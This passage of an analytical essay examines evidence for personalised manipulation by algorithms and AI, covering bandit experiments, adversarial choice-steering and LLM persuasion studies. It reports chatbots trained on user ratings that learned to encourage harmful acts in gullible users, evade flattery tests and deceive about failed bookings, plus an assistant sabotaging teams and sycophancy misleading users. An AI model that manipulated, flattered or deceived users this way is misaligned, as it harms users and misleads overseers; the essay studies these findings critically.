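A *contextual bandit* is an algorithm that picks an action for each situation, observes the result and shifts towards actions that have worked. One common version, *Thompson sampling*, takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. For the countdown, it works like this:

1. Start with a rough guess about the countdown's effect on Ana, based on other users.
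2. When she opens the game, record the context, such as whether she has just failed a level three times.
3. Calculate the probability that the countdown would make her play longer in that context.
4. Show it with that probability. If the figure is 74 per cent, she has a 74 per cent chance of seeing it.
5. Record how long she plays over the next hour.
6. Update the estimate and repeat.

The calculation in step 3 needs a model of how the context matters. A simple one is

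play time = baseline(context) + A × (β₀ + β₁ × F) + noise

where A is 1 if the game shows the countdown and F is 1 if Ana has just failed three times. The countdown's effect is β₀ normally and β₀ + β₁ after three failures.

Leaving context aside, suppose the company starts from the running example, in which effects vary across users around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 30 days of coin flips, Ana's measured effect is 0.2. Shrinkage reduces it to about 0.05, with a remaining uncertainty of about 0.09. The probability that the true effect is above zero is 74 per cent, so the game shows her the countdown about three-quarters of the time. If later results also show a positive effect, that share rises towards 100 per cent.

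### What randomising solves

Only chance and what the game has recorded determine whether Ana sees the countdown, so the algorithm removes confounding from the company's own actions. The company also knows the exact probability of each prompt, which an analyst of ordinary logs has to estimate.

It still has to use those probabilities. Suppose the game shows Ana the countdown on 30 per cent of occasions in June and 80 per cent in December, when she plays more anyway because of the holidays. A simple comparison of occasions with and without the countdown would include some of the extra holiday play in the countdown's estimated effect. Weighting each result by the recorded probability corrects this.

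The noise remains, and the algorithm can even make it harder to average out. If it shows the countdown with a constant probability p, the error variance of the estimated effect after n decisions is

s² / (n × p × (1 − p))

A coin flip gives 4s²/n, the smallest possible value. At p = 0.8 the company needs 56 per cent more decisions for the same precision, and at p = 0.95 it needs more than five times as many, because it rarely sees what Ana does without the countdown. If an algorithm quickly settles on a prompt, the company therefore takes longer to find out whether that prompt was the right choice.

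Drift still limits how closely any algorithm can follow a person who keeps changing. The algorithm can also miss delayed outcomes. If the countdown adds five minutes tonight but makes Ana more likely to delete the game next month, an algorithm that measures only the next hour will keep showing it. The company could instead optimise for whether she is still playing after three months, but she would supply only four results a year. It could more easily compare two prompting policies on a million users and learn which is better on average.

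### What HeartSteps learned about its users

The later HeartSteps trial used Thompson sampling to prompt 91 people with mildly raised blood pressure to move. The algorithm decided five times a day whether to send a suggestion and measured success by the number of steps in the next half-hour. It started from the results of a pilot study and then learned about each person separately. In the first week of prompting, it sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 25 per cent. After that, it updated its estimates every night and kept the probability between 20 and 80 per cent, so it kept testing both options.

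The designers also made some allowance for effects that changed over time or appeared later. The algorithm kept a running total of recent prompts, with each prompt's weight halving in a little under three days, so it could learn that suggestions worked less well on people who had just received many. It favoured a suggestion only if the expected benefit exceeded the estimated later harm from prompting too often.

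*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the algorithm had learned about individuals, using its daily forecasts of whether a suggestion would help each user. Of the 63 users with enough usable data, 18 had forecasts that pointed the same way on at least 90 per cent of days. This consistency does not by itself show that the algorithm had worked out what suited these people, because each forecast reuses nearly all the earlier data, so a few lucky weeks at the start can keep the forecasts positive for a long time.

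Ghosh and colleagues tested how often chance alone would produce such patterns. They fitted a model to each user's step counts, set the effect of suggestions to zero, and reran the algorithm 500 times. In about 20 per cent of these simulated trials, the number of users with consistent forecasts was more extreme than the 18 in the real trial. Judged by this total, the apparent personalisation could easily have been due to chance.

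The total combines two very different results, though. In the real trial, suggestions seemed consistently helpful for 17 users and consistently unhelpful for one. Every simulated trial had fewer than 17 users in the helpful group and more than one in the unhelpful group, probably because the allowance for later harm counts against suggestions that do nothing. Ghosh and colleagues also compared each of the 18 users with that user's own simulations, and 13 had a pattern that almost never appeared by chance. Even if "almost never" meant 5 per cent of the time, chance would explain only about three such users out of 63.

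This is good evidence that the algorithm detected real effects, but it doesn't show that those effects differed between people. The simulations assumed that suggestions had no effect on anyone. Many users would also have consistently positive forecasts if suggestions helped everyone equally, and the first HeartSteps trial had already found that suggestions worked on average. To test for individual differences, the researchers would have to give every simulated user the same positive effect and check whether the real forecasts varied more than the simulated ones.

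Ghosh and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had learned to use three features of the context. For each feature, they ran simulations in which it made no difference to the effect of a suggestion.

| Feature | Users with enough data | Users with a consistent difference | Comparison with simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the user's activity at that time of day had recently been more variable than usual | 60 | 39 | More than in any of them |
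| Whether the user was away from home and work | 12 | 7 | More than in any of them |
| Whether the user had recently been using the app a lot | 43 | 4 | Almost all had at least as many |

The designers had expected all three features to matter, but the evidence supports only variability and location. The differences for both mostly went in the same direction, with the algorithm forecasting more benefit when a person's routine was steady and when they were at home or at work. That looks more like a general rule about when to make a suggestion than a set of personal levers. Ghosh and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory, and it assumes that the algorithm's model of step counts is correct and doesn't change over the 90 days.

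### Steering choices in the laboratory

Whereas HeartSteps was designed to help its users, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an algorithm, which they called an adversary, to steer people towards choices the researchers had picked in advance (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*).

In Dezfouli and colleagues' main experiment, people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. Each square had to pay on exactly 25 of the 100 trials, so the adversary couldn't reward the target square more often. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary, then trained the adversary on this network. Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70 per cent of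 the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference.

The adversary succeeded mainly by hiding rewards. In simulations, it put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. For example, some simulated players tended to return to the target after they tried the other square and weren't rewarded. The adversary put the other square's rewards on those next trials, so the players never saw them.

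This adversary did respond to each player's choices and rewards, so someone who kept switching got a different schedule from someone who didn't. But the network had learned how choices follow from rewards entirely from other people's data, and its settings stayed the same for every new player. It had to track what a player had just done and predict what they would probably do next, which is much easier than working out how that player's responses differ from everyone else's.

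In another experiment, the adversary had no information about the individual. People had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary rearranged the order to cause as many mistakes as possible, mostly by placing more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, so the adversary raised errors by almost a quarter using only a weakness that many people share.

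In the third experiment, people chose how much money to send the adversary in each of ten rounds. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the adversary chose how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it returned a lot at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It adjusted repayments to what each person invested, but the basic strategy would work on almost anyone who responds to generosity with trust.

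CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where two of the researchers worked, announced that the machine had "identified and targeted vulnerabilities in people's decision-making". This claim is true of people in general, but a reader could easily think the machine had found each player's personal weakness.

A later experiment suggests that a better model of people can make an attack more harmful. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked normally with human teams for ten rounds, then spent fifteen trying to lower their scores. With some teams the attacker used a psychological model of people, and with others it used a model learned from data. The attacker did significantly more damage with the learned model, although the test involved only 25 teams. The experiment compared two ways of modelling people, so it doesn't show how much the attacker gained from knowing a particular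 team.

### Choice engineering

Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test people on the best schedule that was the same for everyone, so their results don't show how much the adversary in the two-square task gained by following each player. The closest comparison comes from Dan and Loewenstein, who designed the task. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) proposed influencing people with mathematical models of choice instead of psychological rules of thumb. It announced a competition to find the schedule that would bias choices most, with separate contests for *static* schedules, which are the same for everyone, and *dynamic* ones, which use the player's earlier choices.

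They tried several schedules on simulated players that followed *Q-learning*, a standard model in which people estimate each option's value from past rewards and tend to choose the one with the higher estimate.

| Schedule | Share of choices for the target |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: the target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% |
| Static, designed for Q-learning | 64% |
| Dynamic, designed for Q-learning | 70% |
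| Static, designed for a different model | 53% |
| Dynamic, designed for a different model | 52% |

The dynamic schedule gained 20 percentage points over chance, and the best static schedule gained 14. So most of the influence in this simulation required no information about the individual. The other six points came from responding to each player's choices. Because all the players learned by the same rule, even those six points need not reflect lasting differences between players.

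There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules, far too many to test on people. The simulation also shows that a designer with an accurate model can search for a good schedule on a computer and test only the best result on real players. With the wrong model, the search produced schedules that did worse than the rule of thumb.

Loewenstein, Dan and Ori Plonsky later ran the competition. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), more than 3,000 people took part as players, and the most effective schedule was based on a model called CATIE. CATIE combines people's tendencies to rely on past results in similar situations, follow trends, repeat their choices and explore. This schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or intuition. In the 2019 simulation, the schedules designed for CATIE had done worst, because the simulated players followed Q-learning.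 Real people's choices seem closer to CATIE. The winning designers had a better account of how people in general learn from rewards.

The competition and the adversary experiments are persuasive evidence that a machine can steer behaviour without understanding each person. But both gave the designer almost complete control over a simple task in which players had little reason to prefer either option. The puzzle-game company controls which prompts Ana sees, but not her budget or her other reasons for playing.

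### Training chatbots on their users' approval

A chatbot can experiment on users without anyone writing a list of prompts to test. Its replies vary between conversations, and if its developer trains it on users' ratings, the replies users rate highly become more common. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones.

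In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. The others preferred responsible advice. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, because they didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

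The usual remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in a ticket-booking one, where the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, as it had without the filter.

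This comes closer to targeted manipulation than the laboratory tasks do, but the model learned to recognise a type of user from background details and use an approach that had worked on similar users. Williams and colleagues created two types, describing gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the therapist and the others as independent. The result held even when no user was called gullible, as long as something in the description distinguished the two types. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so the model could not try several approaches on the same person.

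Williams and colleagues point out that users' ratings are riskier in this respect than paid raters' because users reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversation. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

They tested no real users, arguing that doing so would be costly and ethically difficult, but they cite a study from the same year in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. A later paper, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), examines how harm could develop over a longer conversation. It models a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but talks to a chatbot that tends to agree. Such a user can become confident of something false. Users who suspect the chatbot of flattery are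 misled much less often, partly because they quickly notice extreme flattery, but some are still misled.

In that model, the chatbot does not need a theory of the individual. It applies one generic lever, the rule "agree with the user", to everyone, and its messages look highly personalised because users hold different beliefs.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how a chatbot's flattery could keep a user coming back and sharing sensitive details, which the chatbot could later use to steer the user towards a hidden goal. This is presented as a possible mechanism to test, and according to the paper, the studies it cites don't establish the full sequence.

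### Why types are easier to find than individual levers

A system that looks for a susceptible type of user can combine results from everyone of that type. Suppose the countdown has an effect of 0.5 on 2 per cent of the game's users and none on the rest. As before, testing Ana alone would take about 25 days. If some recorded cue identifies the susceptible users, the company can instead run one trial on each of many such users.

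The table shows how many users are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect among those with the cue. It assumes that differences between people double the variance of play time. The imperfect cue picks out 90 per cent of susceptible users, but also 10 per cent of everyone else.

| | Perfect cue | Imperfect cue |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users with the cue who are susceptible | 100% | 16% |
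| Average effect on users with the cue | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Users needed to detect it | 13,000 | 90,000 |
| Users needed if it is one of 1,000 possible cues | 38,000 | 275,000 |

So a game with a million users could find even the imperfect cue by making one decision about each user. Searching 1,000 cues only triples the number of users needed, because the company can test every cue on the same data. It can't do that with 1,000 prompts on Ana.

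But with the imperfect cue, 84 per cent of the people the company targeted would not respond to the countdown. This hardly matters if showing an unnecessary countdown does the company no harm. It matters more in a case like the therapy chatbot, where users who aren't susceptible give harmful advice a bad rating. If a bad rating counts against the chatbot as much as a good one counts for it, targeting produces a net gain only when more than half of the users with the cue are susceptible. Williams and colleagues' simulated descriptions separated the two types far more clearly than this cue does, so their result doesn't show how readily a model would target real people whose susceptibility is harder to recognise.

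A chatbot could try to go beyond types by remembering each user or by training a separate version of itself on each user's ratings. Williams and colleagues expect separate versions to worsen the effects they found. But such a chatbot could learn how Ana differs from other people of her type only from her own responses. If she rated one reply a day, and the noise were the same as in the running example, the chatbot would need about four months to detect an effect of 0.5 and more than eight years to detect one of 0.1.

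## What personal data has added in persuasion experiments

A chatbot would need months or years to learn how to influence Ana from her own ratings alone. It could save that time if facts already on record, such as her age, politics or personality, showed what to say to her. Researchers have tested this idea with adverts for about a decade, and more recently with messages written by language models.

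Persuasion experiments are hard to compare because they measure personalised messages against different alternatives. Suppose a message written for people like Ana raises her support for a policy by eight points, a message written for people unlike her raises it by three, and a good generic message raises it by seven. A researcher who compares the first two finds a five-point advantage. But a campaign could gain seven points with the generic message, without knowing anything about her, so targeting adds only one point.

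### Matching adverts to personality

*Psychological targeting* means inferring people's personalities, usually from what they do online, and choosing messages to suit them. Cambridge Analytica made it notorious. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company shut down in 2018 after investigations in several countries. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical* describes how academic research on personality helped it to profile 230 million Americans. Neither the number of profiles nor Nix's promotion is evidence that the company changed anyone's vote.

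Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) provide better evidence in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, which reports three advertising campaigns they ran on Facebook. Advertisers could select users by what they had "liked" but not by personality, so the researchers used a database of personality questionnaires to find Likes typical of introverts, such as the television series *Stargate*, and of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh". In the campaign for a British beauty retailer, they showed women in each group adverts designed for introverts or for extraverts. The campaign reached 3.1 million users and led to 390 purchases. The table gives purchases per 100,000 users reached.

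| | Advert for introverts | Advert for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted users | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted users | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Users who saw the advert meant for their own type were 54 per cent more likely to buy than users who saw the other one. But with equal numbers of each type, showing everyone the advert for introverts would have produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000 users, compared with 15.1 from matching. The gain from targeting is therefore 1.5 purchases per 100,000, or 11 per cent. Even this gain, which comes entirely from the extraverts, is uncertain. In two groups of about 800,000 extraverts each, 117 bought after seeing the advert for extraverts and 90 after seeing the one for introverts. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

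The two comparisons gave different results in the second campaign, which was for a crossword app. Users whose advert matched their openness to new experience were 31 per cent more likely to install the app than users with a mismatched advert. However, the advert designed for people low in openness did better than the other advert in that group and at least as well among people high in openness, so showing it to everyone would have produced slightly more installs than matching.

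In the third campaign, the researchers advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. A message about winding down after a hard day led to 15 per cent more installs than the company's usual call to "intense action". The campaign had a single target audience, so this was a better message for the whole group and didn't require choosing different messages for different people.

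Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned users to adverts. Facebook's algorithm chose which introverts saw each advert, so the results may be partly due to differences between the people shown each one, a problem known as divergent delivery. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain the results. To produce the whole pattern in the first campaign, the algorithm would have had to show the introvert advert to the introverts who were keener to buy, and the extravert advert to the extraverts who were keener to buy. That could happen because the algorithm learns separately for each campaign. The purchase totals can't rule it out, and the same doubt applies to the 11 per cent gain.

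Later experiments have also found advantages for matched messages. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that political adverts were slightly more persuasive when they fit people's personalities more closely. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings about such adverts in three studies and found that the advantage remained (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*). Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, these messages were more influential than non-personalised ones.

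Language models can now write personality-matched adverts about as well as people can. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to choose between AI-written and human-written adverts tailored to openness or neuroticism. Participants preferred the AI-written adverts 51.1 per cent of the time. In a second experiment with 800 people, the adverts used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, and participants preferred the AI-written ones 59.1 per cent of the time. Both experiments compared AI with human writers, so they don't measure what personalisation added or show that general appeals work better than personal ones.

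### Adverts chosen by experiment

A fair test of personalised messages needs a strong generic message for comparison. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) found one by testing a set of political messages on one group of people, and they trained a model on the results. They then showed new participants the message that had done best overall, a message chosen at random, or the message the model predicted would work best for someone with their characteristics.

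MIT News reports that the targeted messages did better than both alternatives. This is the clearest evidence that some personal data can improve on a good generic message, although the advantage depended on the issue. The model used one to four characteristics of each participant, and using several worked no better than using one. As with the reminders to students, the model could learn most of what it could about differences in response from very little information.

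This method selects from prewritten messages. A language model can instead write a new message for each person, which might make better use of detailed data.

### What happens when the profile is wrong

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Some participants received a message tailored to one to nine of their own demographic and political attributes. Others received a message tailored to attributes they didn't have, or a generic message. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

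| Issue | True profile | False profile | Generic | True profile minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 | +1.65 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 | −4.65 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 | −2.75 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 | −0.66 |
| All four | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 | −1.37 |

The false profiles are a useful control because they separate two effects of personalising. Writing for any particular kind of person changes a message, for example by narrowing its arguments, and writing for the right kind of person may then make it more persuasive. In this experiment, messages tailored to a false profile did 3.08 points worse than the generic message, and messages tailored to the true profile did 1.71 points better than those tailored to a false one. If the experiment had compared only true and false profiles, those 1.71 points would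 have looked like a benefit of personalisation, although a campaign would have done better on average to ignore the profiles.

The overall loss of 1.37 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.226). Based on that p-value, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.9. But the generic message did significantly better on China and NATO. Each additional personal attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which is also consistent with no effect.

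Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have had a poor or stereotyped idea of what particular groups believe. If the second explanation is right, a better model might succeed with the same data. They describe their results as a probable lower bound on what language models can do with personal data.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used the same control to study donations. Participants saw six short social media posts from cancer charities, three written by people and three by GPT-4.5, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Each set of three had one generic post, one written for the participant's demographic group and one written for a very different group. The groups were 24 combinations of age, sex, political leaning and religiosity.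 A young, left-leaning, non-religious woman might see an appeal meant for an older, right-leaning, religious man.

In the first study, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts did worst. In the second, with 642 people, the average personalised post received 13.7 per cent of the bonus, the generic post 11.1 per cent and the falsely personalised post 11.0 per cent. Targeting gained 2.6 per cent of a ten-cent bonus, or about a quarter of a cent per post. False personalisation did not measurably reduce donations this time, so the gain came from improving on the generic post.

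It isn't clear why only the second study found a gain. Both studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the second used new human posts, and the people who wrote the personalised ones were writing for people like themselves. These writers may have known what would appeal to their own group, but the benefit of personalising didn't differ significantly between human and AI posts. Participants rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones in either study.

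Even a reliable gain of this kind might not mean larger donations overall. All six charities competed for the same ten cents, so a personalised post could raise donations to its own charity by diverting money from the other five.

### Conversations and the quantity of argument

A language model in conversation can respond to what a person says as well as to a profile. The strongest evidence for personalisation in this setting comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people take part in ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

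GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 per cent when it had personal data and by 21.9 per cent when it did not, both compared with a human opponent who had no personal data. Personalisation therefore increased GPT-4's odds by about 49 per cent (1.812 divided by 1.219). This difference is only just statistically significant (P = 0.04), so the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than double the odds. Human opponents did no better with the data than without them.

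The design makes this gain hard to interpret. GPT-4 received the personal data together with an instruction to use them "astutely" to craft more persuasive arguments, so the comparison includes any effect of that instruction. Giving GPT-4 the same instruction with a false profile could have helped separate the two effects. GPT-4 without personal data was also a weak opponent. Debates in every condition except personalised GPT-4 tended to harden people's views in favour of the side they had been told to argue. Both versions of GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the experiment tested the effect of a profile only when there was little room for argument.

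*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models in conversation and randomly assigned them different persuasion strategies. Personalisation added little to persuasion, and much less than information did. According to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the most successful strategy was to provide plenty of information, which moved opinion 2.26 points further than a plain instruction to persuade. Conversations that contained more checkable factual claims also tended to be more persuasive.

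Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared leading models with skilled people. The people included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned more if they did well. The AI, which was instructed to provide information, still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. None of the 275 people in the first two studies was more persuasive than the AI's average after accounting for chance.

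The next experiment tested why the AI was more persuasive than the debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The limit changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, so the experiment doesn't show that the missing claims caused the whole loss. However, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

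This advantage is largely generic. It was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. It also extended to behaviour. When instructed to describe concretely what a donation achieves, the AI raised donations from a one-pound bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Most of the effect on opinions faded, from 12.9 points immediately after a conversation with the AI to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later.

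One possible reason that making many claims is persuasive, which Hackenburg and colleagues point out, is that a longer list may be more likely to include the argument to which a particular person is most receptive. Suppose each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of being one that would sway Ana. Twelve claims would then include at least one such claim 46 per cent of the time, and 37 claims would do so 85 per cent of the time. The AI could sway her without knowing which claim would work, so personal data would add little. The study's results are equally consistent with each claim adding a little persuasion for everyone, or with people taking a long list as a sign of a strong case.

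In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen and colleagues found no overall advantage in telling models to rely on information, the instruction that had done best in the *Science* study. It seemed to help Claude and Grok models but made GPT-5 much less persuasive. GPT-5 shifted about 20 per cent of people to its side of an issue with the plain instruction, compared with 11 per cent when told to rely on information. The best generic strategy depends on the model, so a developer has to test for it before measuring what personal data add.

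### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Unlike age or politics, a person's reactions change during a conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could use physical signs of those reactions. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received a summary of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

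Before participants knew when the chatbot had the signals, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with them and 2.33 without. Across all four conversations, the signals were associated with an additional shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved at least one point towards its position in 53 per cent of conversations with the signals and 26 per cent of those without.

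These are large differences for such a small study, but they can't be attributed to the signals alone. When the chatbot had the signals, it was also instructed to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply. In the comparison condition, it had neither the signals nor these instructions. In a preliminary test, the model needed both to adapt visibly to emotion. Judges saw this adaptation in 99.6 per cent of comparisons when the model had both, but in only 15 per cent when it had the instructions alone. The test measured whether the replies looked adapted, not whether they were persuasive or whether the model had read the person's emotions correctly.

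Another possible explanation is that the chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the signals. About 68 per cent of its replies contained a question, compared with 92 per cent when it didn't have them. Participants may simply have found a style with more statements and fewer questions more convincing. If so, the same style might have worked on everyone without any sensors. Giving the model another participant's signals, with the same instructions, would test this, as false profiles do for written messages.

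Even if the signals help, they may only let a system recognise a passing state, such as agitation, and apply a rule that works on anyone in that state.

### Why successful conversations can mislead

Instead of running these experiments, a developer with thousands of recorded conversations could look for what the most persuasive ones had in common. Chen and colleagues did this with 4,790 conversations about immigration and the minimum wage. They had one language model suggest ten persuasion tactics and another rate how prominent each tactic was in every conversation, from 1 to 5.

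Calls to action, such as urging the person to sign a petition, had the strongest link with persuasion. Each additional point on the tactic's rating was associated with a further shift of 0.38 points towards the chatbot's view on a five-point scale. Challenging or rebutting the person was associated with a shift of 0.33 points in the opposite direction. Citing sources and numbers had almost no link with persuasion.

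Chen and colleagues warn that these links don't show what caused the shifts, because a chatbot may choose its tactics according to how receptive the person seems. It makes sense to suggest a petition to someone who is coming round, and to rebut someone who keeps objecting. Suppose that in 100 conversations, half of the people are receptive and move one point whatever the chatbot does, while the other half don't move at all. If the chatbot calls for action in 40 of the receptive conversations and 10 of the resistant ones, the results are:

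| | Conversations | People who move one point | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a call to action | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Without one | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

The call to action seems to add 0.6 points although it has no effect. This is the same kind of confounding as the link between Ana's late scrolling and her spending. The estimates barely changed when Chen and colleagues compared only conversations with the same model and instructions, but that adjustment can't remove differences between the people.

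Unless a chatbot randomises its tactics, its history with Ana could be misleading in the same way. If it tends to say certain things once she has already begun to agree, she could appear susceptible to them.

### The targeting gains side by side

The table compares personalised messages with the best generic alternative in each study. The outcomes have different units, so the gains can't be averaged.

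| Study | Personal data | Sample | Outcome | Personalised minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, beauty retailer | Extraversion, inferred from a Like | 3.1 million Facebook users | Purchases | +1.5 per 100,000 users |
| Matz and colleagues, crossword app | Openness, inferred from a Like | 84,176 users | Installs | −29 per 100,000 users |
| Tappin and colleagues | One to four characteristics | New participants in a two-stage experiment | Persuasion on political issues | Positive, but depends on the issue |
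| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine attributes | People recruited online | Support for a policy | −1.4 points out of 100, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | 300 people who debated GPT-4 | Agreement after a debate | Odds 49% higher |
| Caffier and colleagues, first study | Age, sex, politics and religiosity | 658 people | Share of a ten-cent bonus | No significant difference |
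| Caffier and colleagues, second study | Age, sex, politics and religiosity | 642 people | Share of a ten-cent bonus | +2.6 percentage points |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | 24 people | Agreement on a seven-point scale | +0.57 points |

In the two studies that found the largest gains from AI conversations, by Salvi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, the generic chatbot was limited to one or two sentences at a time, and the personalised version had additional instructions as well as additional data. These studies show that an AI system with personal data can beat a limited one without them, but not that it would beat a generic system allowed to write at length.

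The small and negative results don't rule out a useful gain either. The standard error in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts was about 1.1 points, so they could reliably detect only gains of more than three points. A gain of one point would still be useful to a campaign that sent millions of free messages. The experiment could also have missed strong levers in a few people, because an extra 30 points for 2 per cent of participants would raise the average by only 0.6 points.

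### Levers that the experiments did not look for

Most of these experiments gave the persuader a few facts that millions of people share. Even the 24 groups in the donation study would each contain several million American adults if they were of similar size. None of the studies in the table used data as detailed as the puzzle game's four years of records on Ana, or a chatbot's memory of hundreds of conversations with the same user. Such data might reveal that Ana worries about money, or that she trusts her sister's opinion more than any expert's. We can infer little about the effect of using such details from the finding that nine demographic facts work no better than one.

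Most of the models were also older. Hackenburg and Margetts used GPT-4, as did Salvi and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues used a version of it. Newer models may be better at turning a profile into an argument, but they are also better at making a generic case, so it isn't clear whether the difference between the two will grow or shrink. Studies that compare AI with human persuaders don't resolve this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 such comparisons, only one of which, from the debates with GPT-4, involved personalisation.

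People may not act in line with what they say after a message. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) studied an AI assistant that argued against expert recommendations, sometimes framing its advice around the user's interests and background. Users tended to side with the assistant over the expert even when its advice wasn't personalised. Some features of the assistant changed how persuasive it was without detectably changing how much users relied on it. Yazan therefore recommends that such experiments include an assistant without personalisation and measure people's decisions.

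The largest gap is the lack of repeated tests on the same person. Nearly all of these experiments test whether a rule such as "use this argument for older conservatives" works on average. They don't try several approaches on one person to find which works best for that person, then check whether it still works best later. The headset study included repeated conversations, but it analysed the average effect of the signals, and four conversations are far too few to establish how any one participant responds.

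Hackenburg and colleagues' three studies of political opinion included 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, or about four each. Because many people took part repeatedly, the data could help to show whether those whom the AI moved a long way on one issue also tended to move a long way on another, which would reveal who is easily persuaded in general. But the AI followed the same information strategy throughout, so the data can't show whether a particular person responds better to evidence or to an appeal to loyalty. Finding that out would take N-of-1 trials of different types of appeal.

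## Forecasting and testing targeted manipulation

Without such trials, anyone who forecasts individual manipulation has to extrapolate. But many well-known warnings could come true even if no system ever found an individual causal lever.

### What the forecasts require

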